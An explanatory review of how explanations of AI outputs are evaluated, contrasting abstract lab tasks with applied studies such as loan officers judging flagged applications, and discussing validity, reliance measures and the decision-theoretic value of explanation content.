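# Basic and applied research on AI explanations: testing explanation content with and without a real application

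## AI explanations and the two ways of testing them

Explainable AI (XAI) is AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people by producing explanations. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation as a presentation of a model's reasoning, functioning or behavior in terms a human can understand. Global explanations cover the whole model, but most XAI methods produce local explanations, which cover a single output.

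A bank might screen loan applications with an AI model that estimates the risk that an applicant won't repay. Suppose the model flags an application from someone with a low income and no savings as too risky, and a short explanation appears next to the flag. A loan officer then decides whether to accept the flag. To test whether the explanation helps, researchers can compare how loan officers at the bank handle real applications with and without it. Or they can build an artificial task that leaves out most details of the bank setting and varies only the information people get.

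### Content, format and context

The *content* of an explanation is the information it conveys, for instance that the applicant's low income raised the estimated risk more than anything else. Its *format* is how it presents that information, such as in a sentence, a bar chart or a highlight on the application form. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) sorts the common formats into numerical, visual, textual and interactive. The *application context* is everything else about the real use, such as the officer's experience, the money at stake, the software and the bank's rules about who is responsible for a bad loan.

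The same flag can come with different explanation content. A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output (for images, this becomes a *saliency map* of the areas that mattered). These numbers depend on the method used. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compares two such methods, Occlusion-1 and SHAP. Suppose the bank's model puts the risk of default at 10% for a reference applicant with an average income and some savings. The risk is 20% if only the income is low, 15% if only the savings are missing, and 40% for the flagged applicant, who has a low income and no savings. Occlusion-1, the simpler method, resets one input at a time to its reference value and records the change. Income gets 40 − 15 = 25 points and savings get 40 − 20 = 20. SHAP averages the effect of each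 input over the possible combinations of the others, so income gets (10 + 25)/2 = 17.5 points and savings get (5 + 20)/2 = 12.5. The SHAP numbers add up to the 30 points that separate the flagged applicant from the reference applicant. The Occlusion-1 numbers add up to 45 because they count the interaction between income and savings twice, so a loan officer would be wrong to read them as shares of a total.

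A *counterfactual explanation* gives a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) explains one loan refusal in two ways, first by saying that Mr. Smith's low income was relevant, and then by saying that he would have received the loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher. The second explanation, the counterfactual, is closer to advice, but the advice may fail if something else about the applicant changes. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives a loan example using a model trained on German credit data. In that example, savings above 100 marks may reverse the refusal only if the applicant doesn't also open a checking account, and the applicant can't learn about this condition from the counterfactual alone.

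A *rule* gives conditions under which the model produces a particular output, such as "if income is below 25,000 euros and there are no savings, flag." Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, generated rules for a loan task with a method that reports each rule's precision and coverage. Precision measures how well the rule predicts the model's output where it applies, and coverage is the share of cases it applies to. A rule with high precision and tiny coverage predicts the output reliably, but only for very few applicants. *ReasonX* (2026) shows the rule behind a rejected credit application beside a contrastive rule that leads to the other decision, so that the applicant can compare them.

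A *concept-based explanation* shows what the model recognized, in larger units than raw inputs. A loan officer might see "unstable income" instead of a dozen salary payments. For an image classifier, this often means showing other images that activate the model in a similar way. Tables of data require a different method. In *ConceptDistil*, Bento, Moreira and colleagues (2022) had fraud analysts label the concepts present in a sample of an online retailer's transactions. They then trained a second model to detect those concepts and to reproduce the original model's fraud score as a weighted sum of them. Strictly speaking, the concepts explain the second model rather than the original. At best, the second model's scores were off by an average of about 0.09 for one of the two fraud models and 0.03 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

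The content of an explanation is easy to confuse with its format. Rago and colleagues explained the predictions of QCancer, a tool that estimates cancer risk, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. The public rated their understanding of SHAP charts at 5.62 out of 10 and of Occlusion-1 charts at 5.49, so changing the content made no real difference. Presenting the same Occlusion-1 numbers as text raised the rating to 6.55. The medical students gave the chart and text versions of Occlusion-1 similar ratings (6.81 and 6.73), so text did not help both groups.

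Other researchers distinguish format from content differently. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compares visual, rule and language explanations and treats all of them as formats, although a rule and a chart of attributions would normally differ in content too. A finding that "format" does or doesn't matter therefore means little unless the reader knows what the study varied.

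### Basic and applied research as a scale

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a handbook for research statistics, defines basic research as seeking new knowledge with no particular use in view, and applied research as seeking it for a specific practical aim. For AI explanations, the basic question is which information people can use and by what mental process, while the applied question is whether a particular system helps people do a particular job better.

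An applied study at the bank would count bad loans granted and good applicants turned away, with and without the explanation. A basic study might test whether people predict later decisions better after learning what would reverse a decision than after learning which input mattered most. That study doesn't need loans, so the researcher could replace the applicants with invented creatures. This would make it an *abstract task*, one designed so that knowledge of a real domain can neither help nor mislead the participants.

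Most studies fall somewhere between basic and applied research. Researchers can pursue both understanding and practical use in one project, as Louis Pasteur did in his work on microbes. They can also keep some parts of the real application and replace others. For example, they can test the real model with lay people, or test professionals on invented cases. Each replacement moves the study part of the way toward basic research.

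*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) is fairly close to basic research. Müller and Klausing simulated an AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger, and explained each judgment with five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Because the AI was fictitious, they could choose exactly which features recurred in those images: the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action, all relevant to danger, and the scene background, which was not. Fifty-nine participants rated the AI higher when the relevant features recurred (60.1 against 48.5 out of 100 for distance). A recurring background made no reliable difference on average (55.0 against 53.6), although it suggests that the AI relies on something irrelevant. These findings concern how people interpret repetition, and they matter even if no railway uses such an AI. The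 setting wasn't fully abstract, though, because participants brought their own ideas about danger. Müller and Klausing suspect that participants may have rated how relevant the features were rather than how well the AI represented them.

Cau and Spano's loan experiment falls roughly midway between basic and applied research. It used a real model, trained on a public dataset of 614 loan requests, and real explanations: feature attributions, rules, counterfactuals and similar past cases. But the 288 participants were online volunteers with little experience of lending, who earned a bonus of 12 pence for each correct decision.

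The study by Rago and colleagues is harder to classify as basic or applied. It used an existing clinical tool, and one of its two samples consisted of future doctors, but no participant had to decide whether to refer a patient. An earlier study by Pálfi and colleagues, which Rago and colleagues took as their starting point, is closer to applied research. It gave practicing British family doctors a chart showing how much each factor contributed to QCancer's prediction. The chart did not improve their trust in the tool or their uptake of its advice. The patients in that study were still fictitious, whereas in the most applied studies professionals use the system on real cases and face the consequences.

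### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) divided evaluation methods into categories that surveys of the field still use. Their categories only partly match the distinction between basic and applied research.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, domain experts do the real task, or a shortened version of it, and the researcher measures how well they do. For the bank, this means loan officers deciding on loans. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much explanations written by people help with the same task. The bank should therefore check whether, for example, a two-line note from a senior colleague helps the officer more than the model's explanation does.

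In *human-grounded* evaluation, participants do a simpler task and can be lay people. This is cheaper, allows more participants and lets the researcher control conditions that vary in a workplace, such as time pressure. Doshi-Velez and Kim require that the simplified task "maintain the essence of the target application."

In *functionally-grounded* evaluation, the researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as the number of conditions in a rule, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or measure in question, though they also allow it when a method is immature or human experiments would be unethical. Computation can also test whether an explanation is correct, which asking people cannot. Nauta and colleagues stress that a correct explanation is different from a plausible one. A loan officer may find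 "low income" convincing when the model relied on the applicant's postcode. Only a test on the model itself, such as changing the income and seeing whether the output changes, will reveal the error. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that only 0.7% of XAI papers include evaluation with people.

The condition about essence is important but vague. Which factors a simplified task has to keep is an open problem, according to Doshi-Velez and Kim, whose candidates include the time available, the user's expertise, and whether the user needs to understand one decision or the whole model. For the loan officer, the answer depends on what the explanation is for. If it is meant to expose wrong flags, a simplified task has to contain wrong flags and give participants some way to notice them. If it is meant to help the officer give a refused applicant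 a reason, wrong flags may matter less, and the task should test whether participants can pass the reason on correctly.

Human-grounded evaluation covers two different activities. A study with lay people may be an inexpensive trial run for a test in a bank, in which case it must keep the essence of the real application. It may also be a basic experiment with no target application, in which case that requirement does not apply. Doshi-Velez and Kim's advice that the claim match the evaluation allows for both. Showing that an explanation improves lending requires loan officers, or at least a closely related task, but neither is needed to show that people grasp short rules faster than long ones.

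### What the studies measure

In *forward simulation*, a participant sees an application, usually with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. The prediction counts as correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. This is a *proxy task*, a stand-in for the real decision. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, describes several related tasks. Participants may have to change an application until the model would approve it, identify the inputs the model uses, or predict when the model will be wrong.

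*Decision accuracy* is the share of participants' final decisions that are right. It depends heavily on the AI's accuracy, because a participant who follows every recommendation is as accurate as the AI. Cau and Spano told participants that their model was about 83% accurate, but deliberately chose eight applications of which it got only five right, so a participant who always followed it would have scored 62.5%.

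*Appropriate reliance* means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a plain agreement rate can't distinguish these. They also describe two ways of counting appropriate reliance. Suppose the loan officer had already decided to refuse, then saw a correct flag and refused. The traditional count includes this case. A newer count includes only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, so it leaves this one out because the advice changed nothing. The newer count requires recording the person's decision both before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did.

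*Ratings* are participants' own reports of how well they understood an explanation, how much they trust the system, or how hard the task was.

These measures can give different results because they test different abilities. A loan officer who has learned exactly how the model works would score perfectly in forward simulation but could still accept all of its mistakes. Someone who knows a lot about lending might catch the mistakes without being able to predict the model's outputs.

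Another weakness of ratings is that people are poor judges of their own understanding. Rong and colleagues report that explanations tend to increase people's perceived understanding of a model but have mixed effects on their tested understanding. In one experiment in their survey, participants rated their own understanding lower after being asked to apply it. Rago and colleagues found a similar gap. Both of their samples rated Occlusion-1 explanations as easier to understand overall than SHAP explanations, but there was no evidence that participants did better with Occlusion-1 when they had to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four options. Scores on that test were mostly close to chance.

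The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports studies in which meaningless or random explanations improved people's perceptions of a system. One way to control for this is a placebo condition. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) includes one in its tests of explanations written by language models, to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of showing any text at all.

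Participants in Cau and Spano's experiment found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature attributions, but there was some evidence that counterfactuals helped them make better decisions. In the planned analysis, neither type met the study's strict threshold for improving accuracy, though counterfactuals came closer. A follow-up analysis separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, and Cau and Spano conclude from it that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct advice. However, their coefficients fit together best if wrong advice was the reference case in their statistical model. In that case, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and hardly changed them when it was right, so the benefit was in helping people overrule bad advice. This result was exploratory and needs repeating. If it holds, a bank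 that chose its explanations by asking people which were clearest would reject the more useful type.

### Internal and external validity

*Internal validity* is how well a study shows that the thing it varied caused the effect. A common threat is that something else varied at the same time. Rago and colleagues had no text version of SHAP, because they saw no way to put it into words faithfully. Their comparison of SHAP charts with Occlusion-1 text therefore changed both content and format, and the higher rating for the text could have come from either. They needed the Occlusion-1 charts to separate the effect of content from that of format.

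*External validity* is how far a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. The obvious threat to it here is the choice of participants, who were lay people in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. A crowd worker who has never granted a loan has little besides the explanation to judge by, but a loan officer may have seen many applicants without savings repay on time and so discount the same explanation.

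Protecting internal validity often weakens external validity, and vice versa. Simulating the AI let Müller and Klausing control every feature of their concept images, but they list the simulation, static pictures and novice participants among the threats to external validity. Moving the study into a control room would remove those threats but introduce colleagues, shift work and workplace rules, any of which could produce a difference between two groups. Researchers disagree about which loss is worse.

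## Arguments for and against removing the application

Suppose the bank runs the applied study. Half of its loan officers see the explanation beside each flag, the other half see only the flag, and a year later both groups have granted about the same number of bad loans. The bank has learned that this explanation didn't help these officers in this software, but it hasn't learned why. Maybe the officers never read the explanation, or read it and found nothing they hadn't already seen on the application form. Maybe the explanation misdescribed the model. Or it may have exposed some wrong flags, but the bank's rules made flags so hard to overrule that nobody tried. The bank would need a different remedy in each case.

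### Why remove the application

Adding an explanation to working software changes more than the information on the screen. Officers need training and time to read the explanation, and they may take its arrival as a sign that management wants them to follow the flags. Random assignment can show that the whole package made a difference, but not which part did. Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that tests of whole explanation systems may be too coarse to trace success or failure to any one component.

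The cause of a positive result can be just as hard to identify. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, describes a highly cited study in which five anesthesiologists predicted low blood oxygen during surgery better when they had a model's suggestions together with explanations. The study didn't test the model's suggestions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Adding that condition would have isolated the effect of the explanations, but each further component requires another condition, and anesthesiologists are scarce. Chaszczewicz also compares two studies of card-fraud detection that used the same problem and group of experts but slightly different setups. One study found better results with explanations, while the other found no significant difference.

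The officers' knowledge causes another problem. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) write in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that experts can often decide from the raw data, so they depend less on explanations of single outputs. When a case is clearly good or bad, users may not look at the AI's prediction. A loan officer who sees a low income and no savings can already guess the explanation. The officer may also fill in what the explanation leaves out. After reading that low income mattered most, an experienced officer may infer that a higher income would have reversed the decision, which a counterfactual would have added. A comparison of the two explanations could then find no difference, although they convey different information.

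When the AI classifies invented creatures, participants can learn how it does so only from what the researcher shows them. This will often make an explanation look more useful than it would be at the bank, where much of it repeats what officers know. The abstract study measures how much people can learn from the content, which is more useful to a researcher who wants to know why one explanation works better than another. A bank choosing software needs to know how much the content adds for people who already know the field, which the bank study measures.

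Null results are also easier to interpret in an abstract task. The researcher can write the AI's rule, which guarantees that the explanation is correct. The researcher can also check that participants read the explanation and calculate beforehand how much an ideal decision maker would gain from it. If participants still do no better, fewer possible causes remain, although lack of effort is one of them.

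### Mook's defense of artificial experiments

One objection to removing the application is that nobody needs to know how people judge invented creatures. The psychologist Douglas Mook answered the general form of this objection in a 1983 article, "In Defense of External Invalidity." Some research, such as an election poll, estimates a fact about the world, and an unrepresentative sample or an artificial setting can make the estimate wrong. But Mook argued that many experiments are meant to test a theory rather than to generalize in this way. The researcher uses the theory to predict what will happen in the laboratory, then checks whether it does.

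One of Mook's examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys. One theory at the time held that infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them. Harlow gave infant monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth, and they clung to the cloth one even when only the wire one gave milk. The theory implied the opposite result, so the experiment counted against it as an account of wild monkeys too. The finding itself didn't have to generalize to the wild, where no monkey meets a wire mother.

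Mook added that an artificial result can be worth having because it shows what can occur, even if it rarely does. Artificiality can also strengthen a generalization. If people with plenty of time, no distractions and a bonus for accuracy can't work out what a chart of attributions means, a hurried loan officer may well fail too. (The officer does know more about loans, so this isn't certain.)

Others made related arguments in the same decade. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, argued that the way theoretical research progresses is a reason not to maximize external validity in any single study. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, thought that both supporters and critics of experimental psychology were judging it by an outdated, largely behaviorist view of science that psychologists studying mental processes no longer shared.

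One theory of AI explanations might be that people use counterfactuals (information about what would reverse a decision) more easily than information about which input mattered most. If participants in a well-run study with invented creatures do no better with counterfactuals, the theory is wrong or needs an exception, and if they do better, it has passed one test. A bank would still have to find out whether its officers read explanations at all.

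Removing the application is defensible when a study supports a theory that carries over to real applications, but some studies produce no such theory. If an experiment finds that rules work better than saliency maps for invented creatures, and the researchers don't know why, they have no theory to apply in a real setting such as a bank. Even a good theory of how people reason with explanations applies only in settings where people do reason with them.

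### Brunswik's objection

The psychologist Egon Brunswik had attacked the standard laboratory experiment long before Mook defended it. In *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments*, Brunswik (1956) contrasted *systematic* design, in which the researcher varies a few things and holds the rest constant, with *representative* design. He thought psychologists applied a double standard, because they sampled people carefully from a population in order to generalize to other people, but made up the situations in their experiments even though they wanted to generalize to other situations too. Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations from the environment too, and to separate the influence of different variables afterwards, in the analysis.

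The main problem with made-up situations is that they separate things that normally go together. Loan applicants with high incomes tend to have savings, but a systematic experiment might give high earners savings and no savings equally often, and do the same for low earners. Loan officers have learned to treat income and savings as partly interchangeable, and in this experiment that sensible habit would look like an error. Cau and Spano's loan study has a similar weakness. The AI was wrong more often in the cases they chose than they had told participants to expect, so anyone who relied on the stated accuracy did worse than they would have with typical cases.

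Representative design, in Brunswik's sense, depends on how cases are sampled rather than on how realistic the setting is. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, a commentary on a 2019 review that favored naturalistic stimuli, argues that the review used Brunswik's terms differently than he did. A study that presented odd cases in a perfect replica of the bank's software would fail his test. Drawing applications at random from the bank's files could satisfy it, even if participants saw them only as a plain list.

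The argument continues in *Representative design* (Holleman, Dhami and colleagues, 2024), a reply to Almaatouq and colleagues' proposal to replace one-at-a-time experiments with *integrative* design, in which researchers map a large space of possible experiments and test many points in it. Holleman and colleagues argue that this can't guarantee that the results generalize, and that representative design addresses the problem directly. Many points in such a space may be combinations of conditions that people rarely or never encounter.

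The first difficulty with representative design is deciding what to sample from. The bank could sample last month's applications, all applications since the last recession or applications at every bank in the country, and might get a different answer each time. Working in a real setting doesn't solve this, because a study at one bank samples only one setting. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists short artificial tasks among the threats to external validity, but also advises treating any single study as evidence about one specific configuration of people, task and AI.

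The second difficulty is that natural samples contain few of the cases that matter most. If the model is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 20 applications contains one wrong flag on average, which is too few to show whether an explanation helps people catch them. And if income and savings always rise and fall together, no analysis can separate their effects.

A researcher testing a theory about mental processes may need to break up natural combinations of features, but Brunswik's objection to doing so is decisive when the goal is to predict what will happen at the bank. A researcher can also compromise by inventing the creatures but letting their features go together as often as income and savings do.

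### Explanations need a purpose

Another objection is specific to explanations. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, 2022) describe an explanation as an attempt to close the gap between what someone understands and what they need to understand for their objective. Without an objective, there is no gap to measure. They criticize studies that ask participants which of two explanations is "better" without specifying a purpose.

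To find out how much the objective matters, Liao and colleagues asked 35 XAI experts to rate the importance of 12 qualities of an explanation, such as being faithful to the model or easy to understand. Each expert considered one of five applications (investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending) and rated the qualities for up to six objectives, or "usage contexts." The researchers then gave the investment version to 32 crowd workers, recruited with a filter for people who own financial assets.

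The ratings depended on the objective. On a five-point scale, the two groups combined rated completeness (covering everything the AI uses) 4.28 for auditing a model and 3.34 for supporting a decision. They rated ease of understanding 3.60 for auditing and 4.07 for supporting a decision. Among the experts, the application made no significant difference.

If that last result holds, what an explanation has to do depends more on the user's goal than on whether the user works in a bank or a hospital. This would support the use of abstract tasks, but the evidence is weak. The survey had only about seven experts per application, so it could easily have missed a real difference. The evidence that the experts' priorities shifted with the objective isn't very strong either (p = 0.038), and the test statistic printed with it is identical to the one for another effect, probably by mistake. Liao and colleagues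 also caution that what people say they would need may not match how they behave.

Chaszczewicz goes further and doubts that any explanation method can be reliable regardless of the task. In her account, researchers usually demonstrate a new method in a simple setting, later tests cast doubt on it, and then the tests give conflicting results. Researchers at first judged saliency maps mostly by eye. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the maps changed when they scrambled the model's internal weights or trained it on random labels. Only two of the methods they tested fully passed, and the rest produced similar-looking maps for models that had learned nothing useful. Later work showed that the outcome of such checks also depends on the combination of method, model and task. In one comparison of methods for explaining models that process networks, such as molecules, a specialized method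 did best on synthetic data, but simpler methods did best on three real datasets.

Chaszczewicz concludes that a method needs either a mathematical guarantee relevant to the task or a test in the application. She cites Bilodeau and colleagues, whose work is an example of a mathematical result relevant to a task. They show that, in general, users of certain attribution methods can't do better than guessing when they try to work out what change would reverse a decision. The result covers methods whose numbers add up to a total, as SHAP's do, and that meet one further condition.

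This is a strong case against promoting one method for every use, but a weaker one against artificial experiments on people. Chaszczewicz doubts that a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues generalizes, because both the task (finding the exit of a maze with an AI's help) and the explanations were simple and synthetic. But Vasconcelos and colleagues used the mazes to test a theory that people check an AI's advice when an explanation makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile, so Mook's defense applies. The theory could fail at a bank, but showing that would take evidence from a bank, and pointing out that the mazes were simple doesn't provide it.

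Both Chaszczewicz and Liao and colleagues have a better case against removing the purpose than against removing the context. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Liao and colleagues use the word "context" for what is really a purpose. A study can keep the bank and lose the purpose, for example by showing loan officers two explanations and asking which they prefer. It can also do the reverse. The result by Bilodeau and colleagues concerns a definite goal, reversing a decision, and involves no application at all. Most goals at the bank have a counterpart with invented creatures:

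| Goal at the bank | Abstract version | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to accept a flag | Decide whether to accept the AI's classification of a creature, when some are wrong | Right classifications accepted, wrong ones rejected |
| Tell a refused applicant what to change | Alter a creature until the AI classifies it differently | Share of changes that work |
| Check whether the model uses a forbidden input | Find out whether the AI uses the creature's color | Share of correct answers |

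An explanation could serve one goal well and another badly. A counterfactual about income, for example, helps with the second goal but may reveal nothing about a forbidden input. Liao and colleagues themselves suggest simplified tasks that fit the goal. For explanations meant to help people decide when to rely on the AI, they propose testing whether people can tell which of its predictions are uncertain. Forward simulation, the usual simplified task, can't measure this.

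Some purposes of explanations are hard to separate from their context. Participants need some knowledge of their own to reject a wrong classification by the AI, so the researcher first has to teach them something about the invented creatures. No task with such creatures reproduces the situation of an officer who has to justify a refusal to an angry customer, and perhaps later to a regulator.

### Effort and stakes

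Participants in an artificial task may also simply not care. Ziadeh and Knoche use this to account for contradictory findings about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an AI's recommendations over one's own judgment. They count nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of those that found it used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal will reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them tasks that weren't part of their work. Three studies with both experts and fitting tasks found much weaker bias, and the four that found none also had both. (These groups add up to 14 studies rather than 13, so the counts are approximate.)

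Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a lack of incentive explains much of the bias. They may be right, but the experts in these studies also knew more than the crowd workers, which alone could have helped them notice bad advice. Most of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions about the future, which Ziadeh and Knoche think makes people rely on AI more. Motivation, knowledge and difficulty changed together, which is the same problem as with the bank's null result. Separating their effects would require varying the stakes while keeping the task and the participants the same, which is much easier in an artificial task than at a bank.

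Researchers can raise the stakes by paying participants, but the 12 pence per correct decision that Cau and Spano paid is a much smaller stake than a loan officer's responsibility for a bad loan. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), a defense of laboratory experiments that draws on research on aggression, argues that generalization depends far more on what the situation means to participants than on how closely it resembles everyday life. By that standard, a plain puzzle that people take seriously is a better guide than a replica of the bank's software that they click through. The article also treats generalization as an empirical question, so neither side can settle it by argument.

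Some kinds of realism are very easy to add to an experiment. Ziadeh and Knoche point out that experts usually form an opinion from the data before they consult an AI, but that many studies show the recommendation first, which increases reliance on it. Participants can give their own judgment first as easily in an experiment with invented creatures as in a hospital study. Changing who takes part is harder, and only 12 of the 41 papers that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed tested systems with the domain experts who were meant to use them.

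### Proposals to combine the two

Sokol and Vogt propose testing the parts of an explanation system separately and then together, as software engineers do. Engineers test each component alone (unit tests), then groups of components (integration tests), then the whole program (system tests), and finally whether it meets the users' needs (acceptance tests). In an explanation system, the parts include the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the chart or text that presents it, and the way the system communicates with the user. A new algorithm for producing counterfactuals would need only computational tests, such as whether the stated change reverses the output, while a new kind of explanation or a new way of presenting it would need tests with people.

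Testing an explanation's content separately from its presentation would prevent a good presentation from hiding bad information. Sokol and Vogt consider an effective but incorrect explanation dangerous, and a correct but ineffective one wasted effort. But parts that work alone may not work together. In the study by Rago and colleagues, text helped the public but not medical students, so a rating of the text format from one group would not have applied to the other. Sokol and Vogt also exempt new counterfactual algorithms from user studies because people have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly. This exemption is hard to reconcile with their warning that user-study results often don't transfer from one setting to another.

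*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports the results of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, that tried to make whole experiments reusable. Shared designs could help because researchers currently measure many different things. One participant had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating XAI across 160 publications. Participants started from the usage contexts of Liao and colleagues to choose what to measure, and worked through examples.

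In the most detailed example, a single intensive-care bed is free and nurses must choose which of ten patients gets it. They first choose alone and then see the AI's ranking of the patients by urgency. One group sees only the ranking, a second also sees counterfactuals, and a third also sees feature attributions that compare patients. The AI is right in 80% of cases, because a lower rate might unrealistically turn the nurses against it. The researcher records whether the nurses choose the right patient and whether they follow the AI when they should. In an optional task, the nurses predict the AI's ranking for new patients.

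Unlike the anesthesiology study, this design can separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation, and it measures people's understanding and their decisions in the same experiment. Researchers could run it with real nurses, or with lay people and invented patients, and compare the results. But the report doesn't specify how to keep the format constant. If the counterfactuals are sentences and the attributions are charts, a difference between the groups may be due to format rather than content. The report contains designs but no results, so it is not yet known whether the designs are reusable in practice.

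Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, think the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what they are for. They had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. About 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, 11% formally defined an explainability goal, and 11% included a user study. When they checked 25 of the model's answers by hand, they agreed with 88%. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Most found the methods helpful, but 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

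One reply is that deep learning also began with methods and left the theory for later. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, measurably better predictions, and that XAI has none. One of them, Srinivas, hopes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* (2026) for an agreed challenge that would do for XAI what the ImageNet competition did for image recognition. But the joint paper doesn't advocate a single benchmark for evaluation with people, because tasks and users differ too much.

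The paper's checklist calls for tests with people in the intended real setting or, where that isn't possible, a computed measure that researchers have validated against people's performance on the specific task, so "foundations" here doesn't mean experiments in invented worlds. For instance, the bank might find that officers catch more wrong flags when similar applicants get similar explanations. It could then use this similarity to screen new explanation methods without a new study of its officers each time.

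Such a measure requires few resources to use once validated, but the validation covers only one task. A hospital would have to validate it again unless someone knew why similar explanations had helped the loan officers. Perhaps the officers were comparing each applicant with the previous few. If so, the measure should also work in other jobs where people compare neighboring cases, and an experiment with invented cases could test this before the hospital recruits any nurses.

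## How much an explanation could improve a decision

When loan officers do no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation may have contained nothing that could have helped them. Researchers can check for this before recruiting anyone by calculating how much a perfect decision maker would gain from the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026) base an evaluation method on this calculation in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Like Liao and colleagues, they think an explanation needs a purpose, but they define the explanation's value numerically, as the improvement it makes possible in a specified decision.

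The researcher first describes the task as a *decision problem*, a standard form in statistical decision theory. It has an uncertain *state* (the applicant will repay or won't), a set of *actions* (grant or refuse the loan) and a *payoff* for each combination of action and state. The decision maker also sees *signals*. At the bank, these are the application, the AI's flag and the explanation. The researcher needs to know how often each combination of signals and state occurs, because this determines how much the decision maker can learn about the state from the signals.

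Let R(V) be the best average payoff that anyone could get after seeing the signals V. To find it, the researcher takes each thing the decision maker might see, picks the action with the highest expected payoff in that situation, and averages over how often each situation comes up:

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | V = v ) ]

Here u(a, s) is the payoff of action a in state s, and v is what the decision maker happens to see. The value of the explanation is what it adds to the advice:

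value of the explanation = R(advice and explanation) − R(advice)

In a hypothetical yes-or-no task, each correct decision earns one point. The AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. The explanation marks 25 of the 100 cases as doubtful, and the AI is right in only 10 of those 25.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Best action | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 marked cases | 10 | 15 | Reverse the AI's answer | 15 |
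| 75 other cases | 70 | 5 | Follow the AI | 70 |

Without the marks, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, which gives 80 correct decisions. With the marks, the best policy gives 85, so the content of the explanation can add at most 5 correct decisions. If participants who see it get 82 right, they have achieved 2 of those 5.

The marks have value only because they change the best action. Suppose the AI had been right in 15 of the 25 marked cases and 65 of the other 75. The marks would still be informative, because the AI would be right in 60% of marked cases and 87% of the rest. But participants would do best to follow the AI in both groups, so the marks would be worth nothing. If participants could also pass a case to a colleague for a guaranteed 0.7 points, the same marks would be worth 2.5 points, because passing on the 25 marked cases would earn 17.5 points, compared with 15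 from following the AI.

### Useless content and unused content

Suppose participants get 80 cases right both with and without the explanation. If its content could not have improved anyone's score, the researcher should look for different content. If it could have raised their score by 5 points, participants missed all of that improvement, and the researcher should find out why.

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) estimated how useful an explanation's content was by training an algorithm to do the participants' task from the same information. In one task, participants judged whether a model's output would rise if a particular input rose. Each condition had 20 participants, who practiced on 15 examples. The table compares them with the algorithm trained on 16.

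| Explanation | Algorithm correct | Participants correct |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| None | 55.6% | 48.6% |

SHAP scores didn't help the algorithm, so it is unsurprising that they didn't help people. A positive SHAP score for income doesn't imply that a higher income would raise the output further. LIME approximates the model around a single case with a simple weighted sum, which comes much closer to showing how a change in income would affect the output. LIME helped both the algorithm and people, but people still fell 25 points short of the algorithm. Without the algorithm's score for comparison, this shortfall would not be visible.

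The amount of content also matters. Another task was to determine whether a model's training data contained a certain error. The algorithm was right 63% of the time with SHAP scores for one case and 99.8% of the time with scores for 100 cases. With 1,000 cases, the algorithm was right every time, while participants who saw charts of the cases were right 67% of the time. A better algorithm might extract more from the same content, so the algorithm's accuracy is a lower limit on what the content offers. Chen and colleagues also warn against treating this accuracy as a forecast of how well people will do.

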